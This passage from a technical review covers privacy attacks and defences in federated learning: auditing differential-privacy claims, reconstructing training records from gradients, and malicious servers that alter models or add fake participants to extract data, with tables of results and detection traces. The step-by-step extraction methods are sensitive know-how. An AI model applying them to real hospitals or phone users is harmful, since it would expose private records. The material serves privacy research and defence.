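An audit checks a stated ε by attacking the training. The auditor trains many models, some with a particular record and some without it, and an attacker guesses which are which. Under differential privacy, the rate of correct "yes" answers (TPR) can exceed the rate of false alarms (FPR) only by a limited factor, so

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

If the attacker says "yes" to 40% of the models trained with the record and 5% of the others, ε is at least ln 8, or about 2.1. A developer who had promised ε = 1 would have a bug. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) describes the statistical version, in which the auditor puts confidence intervals around both rates before comparing the result with the promised ε. The same formula applies to the best membership attack that Bai and colleagues tested on undefended joint training. It identified 12% of members while wrongly flagging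 one non-member in a thousand. No system with a record-level ε below about 4.8 would allow this.

Ponomareva and colleagues warn that a subtle bug can cancel the entire privacy guarantee without anyone noticing. Even experts make mistakes, as the error in the first DP-FTRL proof shows. An audit can catch such errors, but passing one does not prove that the guarantee holds.

Large values of ε also take a lot of computation to test. Even an attack that never misses can only show that ε is at least 8 if its false-alarm rate is below about 1 in 3,000. Establishing such a low rate with 95% confidence requires training about 9,000 models and seeing no false alarms. *UniAud* (2025) builds on an approach that needs less computation because it randomly includes or leaves out many records in a single training run.

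Whether the true leak is much smaller than the promised ε depends on what the attacker sees. According to *UniAud*, earlier audits found that the bound for noisy gradient descent is tight when the attacker sees every step, which is the worst case the bound assumes. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* says there is good reason to hope that the true ε is much smaller than the proven one in practice. There is less reason to hope for this in joint training than in central training, because participants receive intermediate models as well as the finished one.

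Two models with the same ε can also leak different amounts. Ponomareva and colleagues report that batch size, learning rate and number of steps affect how much an attacker can recover, even when the noise is set to give the same guarantee. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) examined whether audits could detect these differences and found almost no correlation (−0.13) between the audited ε and the models' measured privacy. The reason is unclear. The audit may have been too weak, or ε may not track the kind of leak the researchers measured.

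### Hospitals and companies

Hospitals can benefit greatly from joint training, but too few take part to hide any one participant. In 2021, 20 institutes around the world trained a model called EXAM to predict how much oxygen Covid-19 patients would need, using chest X-rays, vital signs and laboratory results. Dayan, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*, report that its average score across the sites, on the same measure as in the Florida study of surgical complications, was 16% higher than that of models trained at a single site. To protect privacy, they tried sharing only 25% of the changes to the model, much as in the 2015 scheme, and accuracy barely fell. But partial sharing doesn't guarantee privacy, and it had already failed to stop property attacks.

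EXAM could not realistically have offered a participant-level guarantee. Suppose 20 hospitals take part in each of 100 rounds and want ε = 5 with δ = 10⁻⁵. By the formulas above, z must be about 10.5. The noise in each entry of the average is then about half of S, the limit on the length of the whole update. Better accounting or correlated noise would help a little, but not nearly enough.

For this reason, participant-level guarantees are rare in joint training between organisations, and studies that use differential privacy there usually protect single records. A hospital can add noise itself while running gradient descent on its own patients' data, so it doesn't have to trust the server or the other hospitals. With thousands of patients, the noise can be tolerable. Protecting single records suits a hospital whose main duty is to each patient, provided it counts all of a patient's records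 as one. It does much less for a company that wants to keep facts about its whole dataset secret, such as a bank that wants to hide its overall fraud rate from competitors.

### Whether updates are personal data

Without a strong guarantee, a hospital in the European Union has to work out whether the updates it sends are still personal data. If they are, data-protection law applies to them as it does to the records. In a joint report on federated learning, the Spanish data-protection agency and the data-protection supervisor of the EU's own institutions advise against assuming that either the updates or the finished model is anonymous (AEPD and EDPS, 2025). Whoever is responsible for the data has to decide this case by case, when the system is first designed, by asking whether someone could extract information about a person in the training data from what the participants exchange.

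For the finished model, AEPD and EDPS refer to Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting such data, directly or through queries, is insignificant, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. An ε can help show that a model is anonymous, but a value of 10 would not be enough to establish it.

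The two authorities still regard joint training as less risky than exchanging the records themselves. They expect that reconstructing training data from updates will usually be impossible, and will otherwise recover only a fraction of the data.

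## From 2017: rebuilding training records from gradients

How much an update reveals depends on the network and on how the participant trains it. In the easiest case, the server can recover a record exactly by dividing one part of the gradient by another.

### One division

In a fully connected layer, each neuron multiplies every number in the record by a weight, adds up the products and adds one more parameter, called the bias. For a record x, the result is z = w·x + b. Let c be the rate at which the loss changes as z rises. A small increase in the first weight raises z by x₁ times as much, so the gradient for that weight is c·x₁. The same increase in the bias raises z by exactly that amount, so the gradient for the bias is c. For the whole neuron,

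weight gradient = c·x

bias gradient = c

Dividing the first gradient by the second gives x. The server receives both gradients, so it can calculate x without knowing c, the label or what the later layers do.

Suppose a record is three pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and c = −0.4. The participant sends weight gradients of −0.08, −0.36 and −0.20 and a bias gradient of −0.4. The server can divide each weight gradient by the bias gradient to recover 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5. Even without the bias gradient, the server would have the picture multiplied by an unknown constant, which is usually enough to see what it shows.

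The same division works in the example of the two hospitals that predicted length of stay. If their model had a bias that started at 0, hospital A's patient would produce a gradient of −16 for w and −8 for the bias. The ratio is 2, which is the patient's severity score. The server also knows that the model predicted 2 days and that −8 is twice the prediction error, so the patient must have stayed 6 days.

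Phong and colleagues used this identity in 2017 to show that the 2015 scheme could leak a participant's data to the server. Sharing only some of the changes is a weak defence. If an upload includes a neuron's bias and a tenth of its weights, the server can recover a tenth of the pixels exactly. This attack assumes an update from a single record, but participants in the 2015 experiments trained on hundreds of images before uploading anything.

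With a batch, the records' gradients add up, so the ratio mixes the records. If a second record, (0.8, 0.1, 0.3), has c = −0.1 at the same neuron, the weight gradients total −0.16, −0.37 and −0.23, and the bias gradients total −0.5. Dividing gives (0.32, 0.74, 0.46), which is four fifths of the first record plus one fifth of the second. If the second record had c = 0.3, the result would be (−1.6, 3.3, 1.1). Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so the server could at least detect that this was not a real record.

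The mixing is less thorough in the many networks that pass z through ReLU, a function that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A record that gives a negative z at a neuron has no effect on the loss through that neuron, so its c there is zero and it drops out of both sums. If only one record in the batch gives a positive z at a neuron, that neuron's ratio is exact, however large the batch is.

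### Searching for data that fits the gradient

Most image networks begin with convolutional layers. Each filter weight touches many positions, so its gradient adds up contributions from all over the picture and the simple ratio fails. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, avoided the problem by letting the attacker guess. The method, known as gradient matching, works like this:

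1. Start with a random record x′ and a random label y′.
2. Compute the gradient they would produce on the model the participant received.
3. Measure the squared distance between this gradient and the real one.
4. Adjust x′ and y′ slightly to reduce the distance, and go back to step 2.

This is ordinary training turned around. The parameters stay fixed and the data change.

For hospital A, the server looks for a patient whose record produces gradients of −16 and −8. A guess of severity 1 and a stay of 3 days produces −4 and −4, a squared distance of 160 from the target. Severity 2 and 5 days gives −12 and −6, and the distance falls to 20. Severity 2 and 6 days matches the target exactly.

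Zhu and colleagues tried this on a 56-layer convolutional network, using handwritten digits, house numbers, small colour photographs and faces. The recovered images were almost identical to the originals, apart from a few stray pixels. Gradient matching recovered the actual training record and its label, whereas the GAN attack of 2017 could produce only images typical of a class. The method also worked on sentences.

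The attack had considerable limits. The search needs second derivatives, so Zhu and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smoother function. The attack worked for batches of up to 8 records and images of up to 64×64 pixels. Batches are harder than single records partly because the order of the records doesn't affect the gradient. Eight records therefore have 40,320 equally good arrangements, and the search can move back and forth between them. Adjusting one record at a time helped. Zhu and colleagues also state that the attack can happen at any point in training, but they tested it only on networks with random initial parameters.

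Later researchers made the search easier, and for a single record they could find the label without searching. The gradient at each of the network's outputs is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if it is the true class. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the third is correct, the gradients are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.7, and the only negative number marks the true class. Zhu, Huang and Xie describe this shortcut and later methods that count the labels in a batch.

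In 2020, Geiping and colleagues changed the method further by comparing only the directions of the two gradients and by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, since real photographs are mostly smooth (Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues, 2025, *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks*). These changes let them recover small images from batches of up to 100. Other researchers confined the search to pictures that a generator trained on similar public images can produce. This rules out most of the meaningless patterns that happen to fit the gradient, but the attacker needs to know roughly what the victim's data look like.

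### Exact recovery of whole batches

A search can end in a blurred or wrong picture, so other researchers kept working on algebraic methods. Zhu and colleagues had thought the ratio could not be extended to convolutional layers because they have far fewer weights than features. Eltaras and colleagues extend it by working backwards. In a typical image network, a fully connected layer follows the convolutional ones, and the ratio there gives the input to that layer. From this input and the known parameters, the server can calculate how the loss depends on the output of the preceding convolutional layer. The filter gradients then provide equations for that convolutional layer's input. The server solves them and repeats the process until it reaches the image. This works even with ReLU, which earlier algebraic attacks on convolutional networks could not handle.

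In 2024, Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues published SPEAR, which they describe as the first algorithm to recover whole batches of more than one record exactly. An honest-but-curious server can use it. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, explain that SPEAR relies on the structure of the gradient and on ReLU. With 20 records and 1,000 neurons, for example, the server has 1,000 different mixtures of the same 20 records. Many other sets of 20 vectors could produce those mixtures, but nearly all of those vectors would have to contribute to every neuron. ReLU stops many of the real records from contributing at each neuron, so SPEAR looks for vectors that reproduce the gradient with many contributions of exactly zero.

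SPEAR recovered batches of up to about 25 large photographs. On a network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer, its successor, SPEAR++, recovered batches of about 65 records but failed at 150.

### The case that real systems are safer

In *SoK*, a review of the field, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) object that researchers usually test these attacks on a participant that puts all its data into one batch, takes one training step and sends the exact gradient. Real participants take many steps, often on a partly trained model, and may compress the result before sending it. Du and colleagues tested how each condition affects attacks that search for the data pixel by pixel or with a generator.

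In the first test, the victim had four or eight small colour photographs from the CIFAR datasets and took one to eight training steps, each using all the photographs. The scores measure how different the recovered images look from the originals, and Du and colleagues consider images that score above 0.1 unrecognisable.

| Local steps | 4 images, pixel search | 4 images, generator | 8 images, pixel search | 8 images, generator |
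|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.040 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.155 | 0.117 | 0.121 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.198 | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Every attack had failed by the fourth step. When the victim instead split its data into small batches and took one step on each, the attacks failed after three to six steps, and knowing the batch size hardly helped the attacker. Federated averaging can take hundreds of steps per round.

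Extra steps interfere with the reconstruction because the server receives only their total, and each step starts from different parameters. Suppose hospital A takes two steps before it reports. Its gradients are −16 and −8 in the first step and −8 and −4 in the second, so the server receives −24 and −12. If it treats these totals as a single gradient, it calculates that the patient stayed 8 days instead of the actual 6.

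It still gets the severity score right, because −24 divided by −12 is 2. With ordinary gradient descent, each step adds a multiple of the same record to the weights and the same multiple of 1 to the bias, so the ratio stays the same after any number of steps. If only one of a participant's records ever activates some neuron in the first layer during local training, the server can compute that record from the final update. Phong and Phuong argue that parameters are safer to share than gradients because, after many steps, the attacker has fewer equations than unknowns. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could recover the entire dataset, but it doesn't rule out recovering individual records.

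Training also makes the search harder. Du and colleagues trained nine image networks for 100 rounds with five participants and attacked the current model in every round. All nine leaked most in the early rounds. For VGG-11, the recovered images were useless after about 15 rounds. Membership inference works better late in training, so an attacker could try to recover images early and infer membership later.

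Larger batches and images also limit the search, partly because different data can produce the same gradient. If hospital A's model had no bias, the server would receive only the −16. A patient with severity 2 who stayed 6 days would produce that gradient, but so would one with severity 4 who stayed 6 days, or one with severity 1 who stayed 9. The same thing happens whenever the data contain more numbers than the model has parameters. In practice the searches failed with much less data than that, and did well only on images smaller than 64×64 pixels and batches of fewer than 30.

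Du and colleagues also counted how many CIFAR-10 images an attacker recovered well enough to violate someone's privacy. The pixel search recovered 67% of a batch of 5, 35% of a batch of 10, 4% of a batch of 20 and none of a batch of 50. These shares are much lower than the 2020 work's batches of 100 might suggest. With a generator, the share was only 0.1% for a batch of 100, but the attacker still recovered the most exposed image in about 9% of attempts. Du and colleagues argue that averages are enough to judge these attacks because images in a batch tend to be recovered about equally well, but their own figures for large batches are a reason to also report the worst case.

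Even a successful search can lose important details. Recovered photographs of clocks had the right outline but did not show the time, and other recovered pictures were missing numbers and text. Generators trained on ordinary photographs also did poorly on drawings and unusual textures.

Taking many local steps also defeated most of the attacks that Zhu, Huang and Xie tested. The best-performing attack adds two layers to the front of the model, which an honest-but-curious server would not do.

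This evidence counts strongly against attacks that search, but much less against attacks that use algebra, which Du and colleagues did not test. They say that an honest-but-curious server can use algebra to recover only a single image, and only from a shallow network. But SPEAR, which they list among the attacks, had already recovered batches of about 25.

### Recover, subtract, repeat

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi return to the basic ratio and get much more out of it. Their server follows the protocol and does the following with one gradient:

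1. It divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient at every neuron, which gives one candidate record per neuron.
2. It runs each candidate through its own copy of the model with every possible label, and calculates the bias gradient that the candidate would have produced. A real record with the right label matches the observed gradient. A mixture of records matches with no label.
3. It calculates the full contribution of each confirmed record and subtracts it from the gradient.
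4. It starts again with what is left.

The subtraction can reduce a mixture to a single record. In the earlier example with two records at one neuron, the gradients totalled (−0.16, −0.37, −0.23) for the weights and −0.5 for the bias. Suppose another neuron responds only to the first record, so its gradients reveal that record. The server can then calculate the first record's share of the totals, (−0.08, −0.36, −0.20) for the weights and −0.4 for the bias, and subtract it. This leaves (−0.08, −0.01, −0.03) and −0.1, and dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives the second record, (0.8, 0.1, 0.3).

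Without subtraction, the server cannot recover some records. A neuron responds only to records on one side of a flat boundary through the space of possible records. A record surrounded by others in the batch can never be alone on its side, whatever the neuron's weights are. Once the server has subtracted the surrounding records, that record may be at the edge, where a neuron can isolate it.

To start, the server also needs a neuron that responded to exactly one record. If each record activated each neuron with probability one half, independently of the others, the chance that a given neuron responded to exactly one of 100 records would be about 1 in 10²⁸. But with real images, some neurons respond to almost everything, while others respond only to rare pictures, such as unusually dark ones. The server recovers these unusual records first, so they are the most exposed. This is a problem for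 medical data, where an unusual record may belong to a patient with a rare condition.

The table shows the percentage of each batch that the attack recovered exactly on a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 99.7 | 94.7 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 100 | 100 | 24.7 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 99.4 | 66.6 | 21.5 |
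| House numbers | 95.9 | 88.1 | 26.8 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 100 | 72.2 | 4.8 |
| Smartphone motion readings | 100 | 47.5 | 11.5 |
| Handwritten characters (EMNIST) | 67.2 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 48.4 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

The paper's abstract reports 94–100% for ImageNet batches of up to 128, which the table supports. Elsewhere the paper gives the same range for image benchmarks in general, but at a batch size of 128 only ImageNet and CIFAR-100 reach it. This attack has the most difficulty with handwritten digits, although they are the easiest images for gradient matching.

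Recovery drops sharply between batch sizes of 128 and 256 because the process stalls when every remaining neuron responds to at least two unknown records. In one batch of 256, it recovered 17 records, then 18, 13, 10 and 3, and stopped at a total of 61. A malicious server can choose parameters that keep the process going for batches of several hundred.

### Where the two sides conflict

The conditions behind these results are narrow. The participant takes one step and sends the exact gradient. The network begins with a fully connected layer followed by ReLU, its parameters are still random, and the calculations use 64-bit numbers, which are more precise than those in most neural-network training. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave federated averaging and convolutional first layers to future work. Averaging is a serious obstacle because, although the ratio can still hold after several local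 steps, the server would have to know how a recovered record affected the model at each step to subtract it, which depends on the records it has not yet found.

Their results therefore don't contradict what Du and colleagues found about local steps or trained models, but the two papers do conflict over batch size and over what an honest server can do with algebra. The searches failed on batches of 30 to 50, but a different method recovered almost all of a batch of 128. A limit found by testing one family of attacks may not hold for another.

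Which conditions are more realistic depends on who is training the model. Du and colleagues' results are the better guide for phones, which run many local steps to send fewer messages and mostly join when the model is already partly trained. Their results are also the better guide for image models, which usually begin with convolutional layers.

A few hospitals that train together on tables of laboratory results may be closer to the conditions of the 2026 attack. Networks for tables often begin with a fully connected layer, and hospitals have good enough connections to exchange a gradient after every step. A hospital that takes part from the beginning may also send an update from an untrained network, and the attacker needs only one such update. Trained models resist the attack better, but this mainly protects participants who join later. Only one of the eight datasets, the motion readings,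 is a table of measurements, and on that dataset the attack recovered every record in batches of 64.

Secure aggregation is a straightforward remedy for such hospitals because it shows the server only the gradient of one combined batch. If ten hospitals each use 60 records, the combined batch has 600. At that size the passive attack recovered at most about 8% of the records. Whoever runs the server would not know which hospital those records came from, but would still have exact copies of them.

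### Pruning, rounding, larger batches and noise

Participants can also change the gradient before they send it. Zhu and colleagues tested several ways of doing this in 2019. In *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, Ren and Zhang (2026) repeated some of the tests with newer attacks on a network with smooth activation functions, which make the attacks easier. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. The last three columns show how similar the recovered images were to the originals, where 1 means identical.

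| Defence | Model's accuracy | Gradient matching (2019) | Geiping and colleagues (2020) | CI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Dropping 90% of the gradient | 89.7% | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| Light noise (0.001) | 87.1% | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Heavier noise (0.004) | 85.1% | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Noise at right angles to the gradient | 90.3% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

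**Pruning** sets the smallest entries of the gradient to zero, much like sharing only the largest changes in the 2015 scheme. Zhu and colleagues found that dropping more than about 20% of the entries made the images unrecognisable. They recommended pruning as the most effective defence that doesn't change the training setup, because other work had dropped more than 99% of the entries without losing accuracy. That advice is now out of date, because CI-Net, a newer attack using a generative network, still produced close copies of CIFAR-10 images after 90% pruning. The attack did worse on chest X-rays, where pruning reduced the similarity between the copies and the originals from 0.95 to 0.36, but also lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 86%.

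It also matters which part of the gradient a participant holds back, because sharing a small part can reveal more than sharing all of it. Du and colleagues attacked an image network called GoogLeNet using only the gradient of one block near the front, which has 2.3% of the parameters. They recovered better images than with the full gradient, with a score of 0.088 compared with 0.205 (lower is better), because the search had less to match.

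**Rounding**, or quantisation, stores each entry with fewer bits. Gradient matching still worked when entries were cut from 32 bits to 16. Using 8-bit whole numbers stopped it, but in Zhu and colleagues' test the model's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 53.7%. Du and colleagues used only two bits per entry, which stopped the main searches on CIFAR-100 and reduced accuracy by at most 5%. The rounding method probably explains the difference, because theirs rounds up or down at random so that the errors average out over many steps.

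Their defence tests were also fairly demanding in one respect, since the victim had only ten images and took a single step. But they accepted accuracy losses of up to 30%, which few hospitals would. They found that an attack designed to work on altered gradients still recovered recognisable images in some cases where the participant had pruned or clipped the gradients. Rounding withstood the attack. It should also disrupt the recover-and-subtract attack, which depends on exact matches, but Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi did not test any defences.

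Clipping alone does little to prevent reconstruction. When a participant shrinks its whole gradient to a maximum length, as in differentially private training, the weight and bias gradients shrink by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

**Larger batches** make every attack harder, but no single size is safe. The original gradient matching stopped at 8 records, and the searches that Du and colleagues tested mostly failed by 50. The recover-and-subtract attack gets at most one record from each neuron in the first layer, so a wider layer gives it more chances to recover records. Increasing the batch from 64 to 128 may add almost no protection on one dataset and nearly complete protection on another, as results on ImageNet and handwritten characters show.

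**Noise** works if there is enough of it. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, noise of 0.001 left the images recognisable and reduced the model's accuracy from 76.3% to 73.3%. Noise of 0.01 stopped the attack but reduced accuracy to 45.3%. Ren and Zhang found a milder trade-off, but the heavier noise in their table still did not fully stop CI-Net.

Ren and Zhang propose adding noise only at right angles to the true gradient and scaling it to the gradient's length. In the version shown in the table, the noise is about five times as long as the gradient. The model can still learn because the true gradient remains in every update at full strength. Accuracy was one percentage point lower than with no defence, and doubling the noise reduced CI-Net's similarity score to 0.08.

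The formal guarantee for this method is weaker than ordinary differential privacy, because Ren and Zhang have to assume that no single record's gradient is much longer than the average gradient of the whole dataset. An unusual record can easily violate that assumption late in training, when the average gradient is close to zero but the model's error on that record is still large. Standard noisy gradient descent does not need the assumption, because it clips every record's gradient before adding noise.

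## From 2021: servers that alter the model to extract data

A malicious server can create neurons that respond to a single record, because it chooses the parameters that participants download at the start of each round. An honest-but-curious server has to wait for such a neuron to occur by chance. The altered model doesn't have to perform its task well, since the server can send it to a few participants for one round and train the real model with everyone else.

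The attacker could be the company that runs the training, a rogue employee, an intruder on the server, or an outside customer of a training platform who may choose the model but cannot make phones upload their data.

### Neurons that respond to few records

Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021), in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, call their altered parameters trap weights. At each neuron in the first layer, a random half of the inputs get negative weights and the other half get positive weights of slightly smaller magnitude. Suppose a neuron's weights are −1, 0.9, −1 and 0.9. An evenly grey picture, with all four pixels at 0.5, gives −0.1. ReLU turns this into zero, so the picture adds nothing to the neuron's gradient. A picture with brightness 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 gives 0.47, so it contributes. Every neuron has its own random pattern, so different neurons tend to pick out different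 records. When only one record contributes to a neuron's gradient, the server recovers that record by dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient, as before.

The table shows the percentage of a batch that the server recovered exactly with 1,000 neurons.

| Data | Random parameters, batch of 100 | Trap weights, batch of 20 | Trap weights, batch of 100 | Trap weights, batch of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
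| Handwritten digits | 6.1 | 95.0 | 54.0 | 29.3 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 25.9 | 91.5 | 55.6 | 25.6 |
| ImageNet photographs | 21.8 | 59.5 | 45.7 | 28.8 |
| Film reviews | 25.4 | 100 | 65.4 | 25.5 |

The paper's abstract says "more than 50%" for ImageNet batches of 100, which takes a wider layer. With 3,000 neurons the figure is 57.9%.

The attack needs careful tuning. On ImageNet it recovered 45.7% of the batch when the positive weights were 1% smaller than the negative ones, but only about 5% when the difference was 2% or 0.5%. This is not much of an obstacle, because the server can tune the weights on a public dataset with images of the same size.

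In a convolutional network, the server also sets the filters to pass the picture through unchanged. Local training hinders this attack by altering those filters. On ImageNet, the copies were nearly exact after one local pass over the data and useless after two. Local training gave no such protection in fully connected networks. When participants held five batches of ten CIFAR-10 photographs, the server recovered 58% of the photographs after one pass and 62% after five.

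Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave the first layer's weights random and change only its biases, so the server can keep recovering and subtracting records for longer. Without any similar data, their server recovered 98% of a batch of 300 ImageNet photographs but only 11% of a batch of 300 smartphone motion readings. When the server could set the biases using a sample of similar readings, it recovered every record in batches of up to 512.

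### A layer that sorts records into bins

In *Robbing the Fed* (2021), Fowl, Geiping and colleagues insert an extra layer whose neurons all measure the same thing, such as a picture's average brightness. The neurons differ only in how bright a picture must be before they respond.

The two three-pixel records from the previous section, (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.3), have average brightness 0.53 and 0.40. A neuron with a threshold of 0.3 responds to both, and a neuron with a threshold of 0.5 responds only to the brighter one. If the server subtracts the second neuron's gradients from the first's, the brighter record's contribution cancels and the usual division gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.3). The server makes the cancellation exact by giving all these neurons the same weights in the next layer.

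The server recovers any record that is alone in its bin. With 128 bins in front of a standard image network, Fowl and colleagues recovered most of a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs almost perfectly. Their formula predicts that 156 bins would expose just over half of the batch. This estimate is too low because the formula treats every way of dividing 64 records among the bins as equally likely. If each record falls into a bin independently, the expected share is about two thirds.

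More records require more bins, which make the extra layer larger, and a very large layer would look suspicious. For huge batches, the server can try to recover just one record with a single narrow bin, which needs few extra parameters. Fowl and colleagues recovered one photograph of a minibus this way from a gradient averaged over 16,384 images. They estimate that the attack exposes one record in every four batches, regardless of batch size. If the records are independent and the bin is well chosen, the chance of exposing a record is about 37% per batch.

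A variant of the layer still works after some local training. When a participant split 64 photographs across eight local steps with a small learning rate, the server recovered recognisable versions of about 70% of them. Many models for text and tables already contain a suitable layer, so the server needs to change only its parameters.

### Making one record outweigh the rest

Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) show in *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification* how a server can make one record dominate the gradient without changing the model's architecture. The server changes the parameters of the last layer, which turns the network's features into a probability for each class.

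Suppose the server is trying to recover a picture of a melanoma from a batch of 100 skin photographs. It sets the last layer so that every picture gets a melanoma probability of 0.001, and so that only the melanoma output sends a signal back to the earlier layers. As before, the signal is the predicted probability, minus 1 for the true class, so a melanoma contributes −0.999 and any other picture 0.001. Even if the other 99 contributions all pointed the same way, their sum would be only about a tenth of the melanoma's. The summed gradient is therefore close to the gradient from one record, and the older search methods can work on it. If the batch contains several melanomas, the server has to separate them by some other feature, which can take several rounds.

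Wen and colleagues describe the copies as high-fidelity and the batch size as unlimited, but the attack recovers only one record per batch. In *ARES*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran the attack on a small image network with batches of 32 to 256. Batch size hardly affected the result, which supports the claim that it is unlimited, but the copies were poor, with a typical pixel wrong by about a quarter of the full brightness range.

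### Ways round secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides which participant sent which update, but the narrow-bin attack works without that information. For a single gradient step, the combined update from ten participants with 100 records each is equivalent to the update from one participant with 1,000. Fowl and colleagues say this reduces the protocol to "secure shuffling", in which the server gets a real record without its owner's name, unless the record itself contains it.

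Trap weights recover much less data from a sum of updates than from a single update. When Boenisch and colleagues averaged the updates from 20 batches of 100 handwritten digits, the share of digits they recovered fell from 54% to 2%. The server can avoid this loss by stopping the other participants from contributing.

In Pasquini and colleagues' attack, the server does this by sending different models to different people. In the earlier example, Ana, Ben and Cleo had the updates 5, 3 and −2, and the server learned only the total, 6. Now the server sends Ben and Cleo a model in which one layer's neurons always give negative values. ReLU turns these values into zeros, so the gradient for that layer and all earlier ones is zero. Ben and Cleo mask their zeros correctly, the masks cancel, and the total for those layers is Ana's 5. This works with any number of participants, and the server knows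 whose update it has. If Ana's model contains trap weights, the server can then extract her records.

The server can also attack all participants at once. Gong and colleagues gave each of ten participants a model with a different small set of working filters, so that each participant's gradients fell in a different part of the sum. They recovered close copies of images from combined batches of 320 and 640.

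A server that selects the participants can also fill the round with fake ones and subtract their known updates from the total. The protocol's limit on how many participants may cooperate with the server gives little protection if the server can register new ones itself. If 999 of 1,000 participants are fake and leave out their shares of the noise, the real phone's update is protected by only about 3% of the planned noise.

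To guard against a server that sends out inconsistent models, the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) recommends checking that everyone received the same one. Participants could each compute a short fingerprint of their model and compare signed copies. They could also use the fingerprint when generating their masks, so that masks based on different models would not cancel and the server would receive only random numbers. Either method would stop the attack on Ana, but not a server that sends everyone the same harmful model, as the narrow-bin attack does. Fake participants would also confirm any fingerprint the server required.

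### Attacks from 2026 that keep the architecture

An inserted layer is the easiest change to notice, so newer attacks do without one. Gong and colleagues assume a malicious server that can change weights and biases but must keep the agreed architecture. They sort records into bins using a fully connected layer already deep in an image network. This recovers the layer's inputs, which are the outputs of earlier layers rather than the images themselves.

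The server reconstructs the pictures by using the fact that images compress well. When a picture is described by frequencies, as in a JPEG file, most of the numbers are close to zero. The server gives the first layer random weights, makes the later convolutional layers pass their input through, and searches for the simplest picture that would produce the recovered outputs.

On ImageNet the copies were practically exact for batches of 32 and 64. For batches of 256, the average score corresponds to an error of about 1% of the brightness range, although an average can combine perfect copies with failures. The sorting attack of Fowl and colleagues did far worse in this comparison than in their own paper, but Gong and colleagues ran it without the inserted layer, its main strength. Gong and colleagues also tested their own attack with federated averaging, but only with local batches of eight.

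*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of telling real recovered records from mixtures, which matters most for tables. A recovered photograph is easy to recognize as real, but a mixture of two people's income records may look like a third person's record. The server sorts records into bins, as in Fowl and colleagues' work, and in each round uses narrower bins wherever it found records.

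To check whether a bin holds only one record, the server also changes the later layers between rounds, which changes how strongly each record contributes. Suppose a bin holds the records (2, 1) and (1, 3). If their strengths are 1 and 1 in one round and 2 and 1 in the next, the total changes from (3, 4) to (5, 5), which points in a different direction. If the bin held only (2, 1), the total would change from (2, 1) to (4, 2), which points in the same direction.

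With 1,000 neurons, this attack recovered all 2,048 census income records held by a participant in 11 rounds and confirmed them all by round 12. It produced no false records. The group's previous method needed 20 rounds even when the attacker knew how close together the records were. After four rounds, it had recovered nearly 1,000 real records and produced about 430 false ones, with no way to tell them apart.

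Diana and colleagues also assume a malicious server that changes only the model's parameters. Their main test needs a participant that computes each update from all its data in one step and accepts a dozen altered models without checking them. A hospital might compute its updates that way, but the attack would not work on a phone that takes part only once.

### Can participants detect an altered model?

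Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, argue that these attacks are not a serious threat in practice, because the ones that extract a lot of data leave traces and the subtle ones need unusual conditions. They point out that common software refuses or ignores parameters for a layer that the participant's own copy of the network doesn't have. That defeats an inserted layer if the participant's software defines the network. Fowl and colleagues assume that the server defines it, so the extra layer loads normally.

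Most of the other attacks do leave patterns that a program could find.

| Attack | What a participant could look for |
|---|---|
| Boenisch and colleagues | Positive weights that are a shrunken, shuffled copy of the negative ones; in image networks, filters that copy their input |
| Fowl and colleagues | An extra layer, or many neurons with the same weights |
| Wen and colleagues | A last layer with zero weights for every class but one |
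| Pasquini and colleagues | A layer that never responds |
| Gong and colleagues | Filters that copy their input; neurons with the same weights |
| Diana and colleagues | A first layer whose neurons all have the same weights |
| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | Random weights with unusual biases |

The two 2026 attacks that leave the architecture unchanged are therefore still fairly noticeable, but some traces are easy to remove. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi draw the positive and negative weights independently, which removes the copied pattern from trap weights and makes the attack work better on most of their datasets.

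Checks designed for one attack can also miss another. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2023) proposed measuring whether one record's gradient outweighs all the others combined. Wang and Li found that this measure immediately detects the attack by Wen and colleagues but is near zero for the sorting layer, which exposes many records without making any of them dominant.

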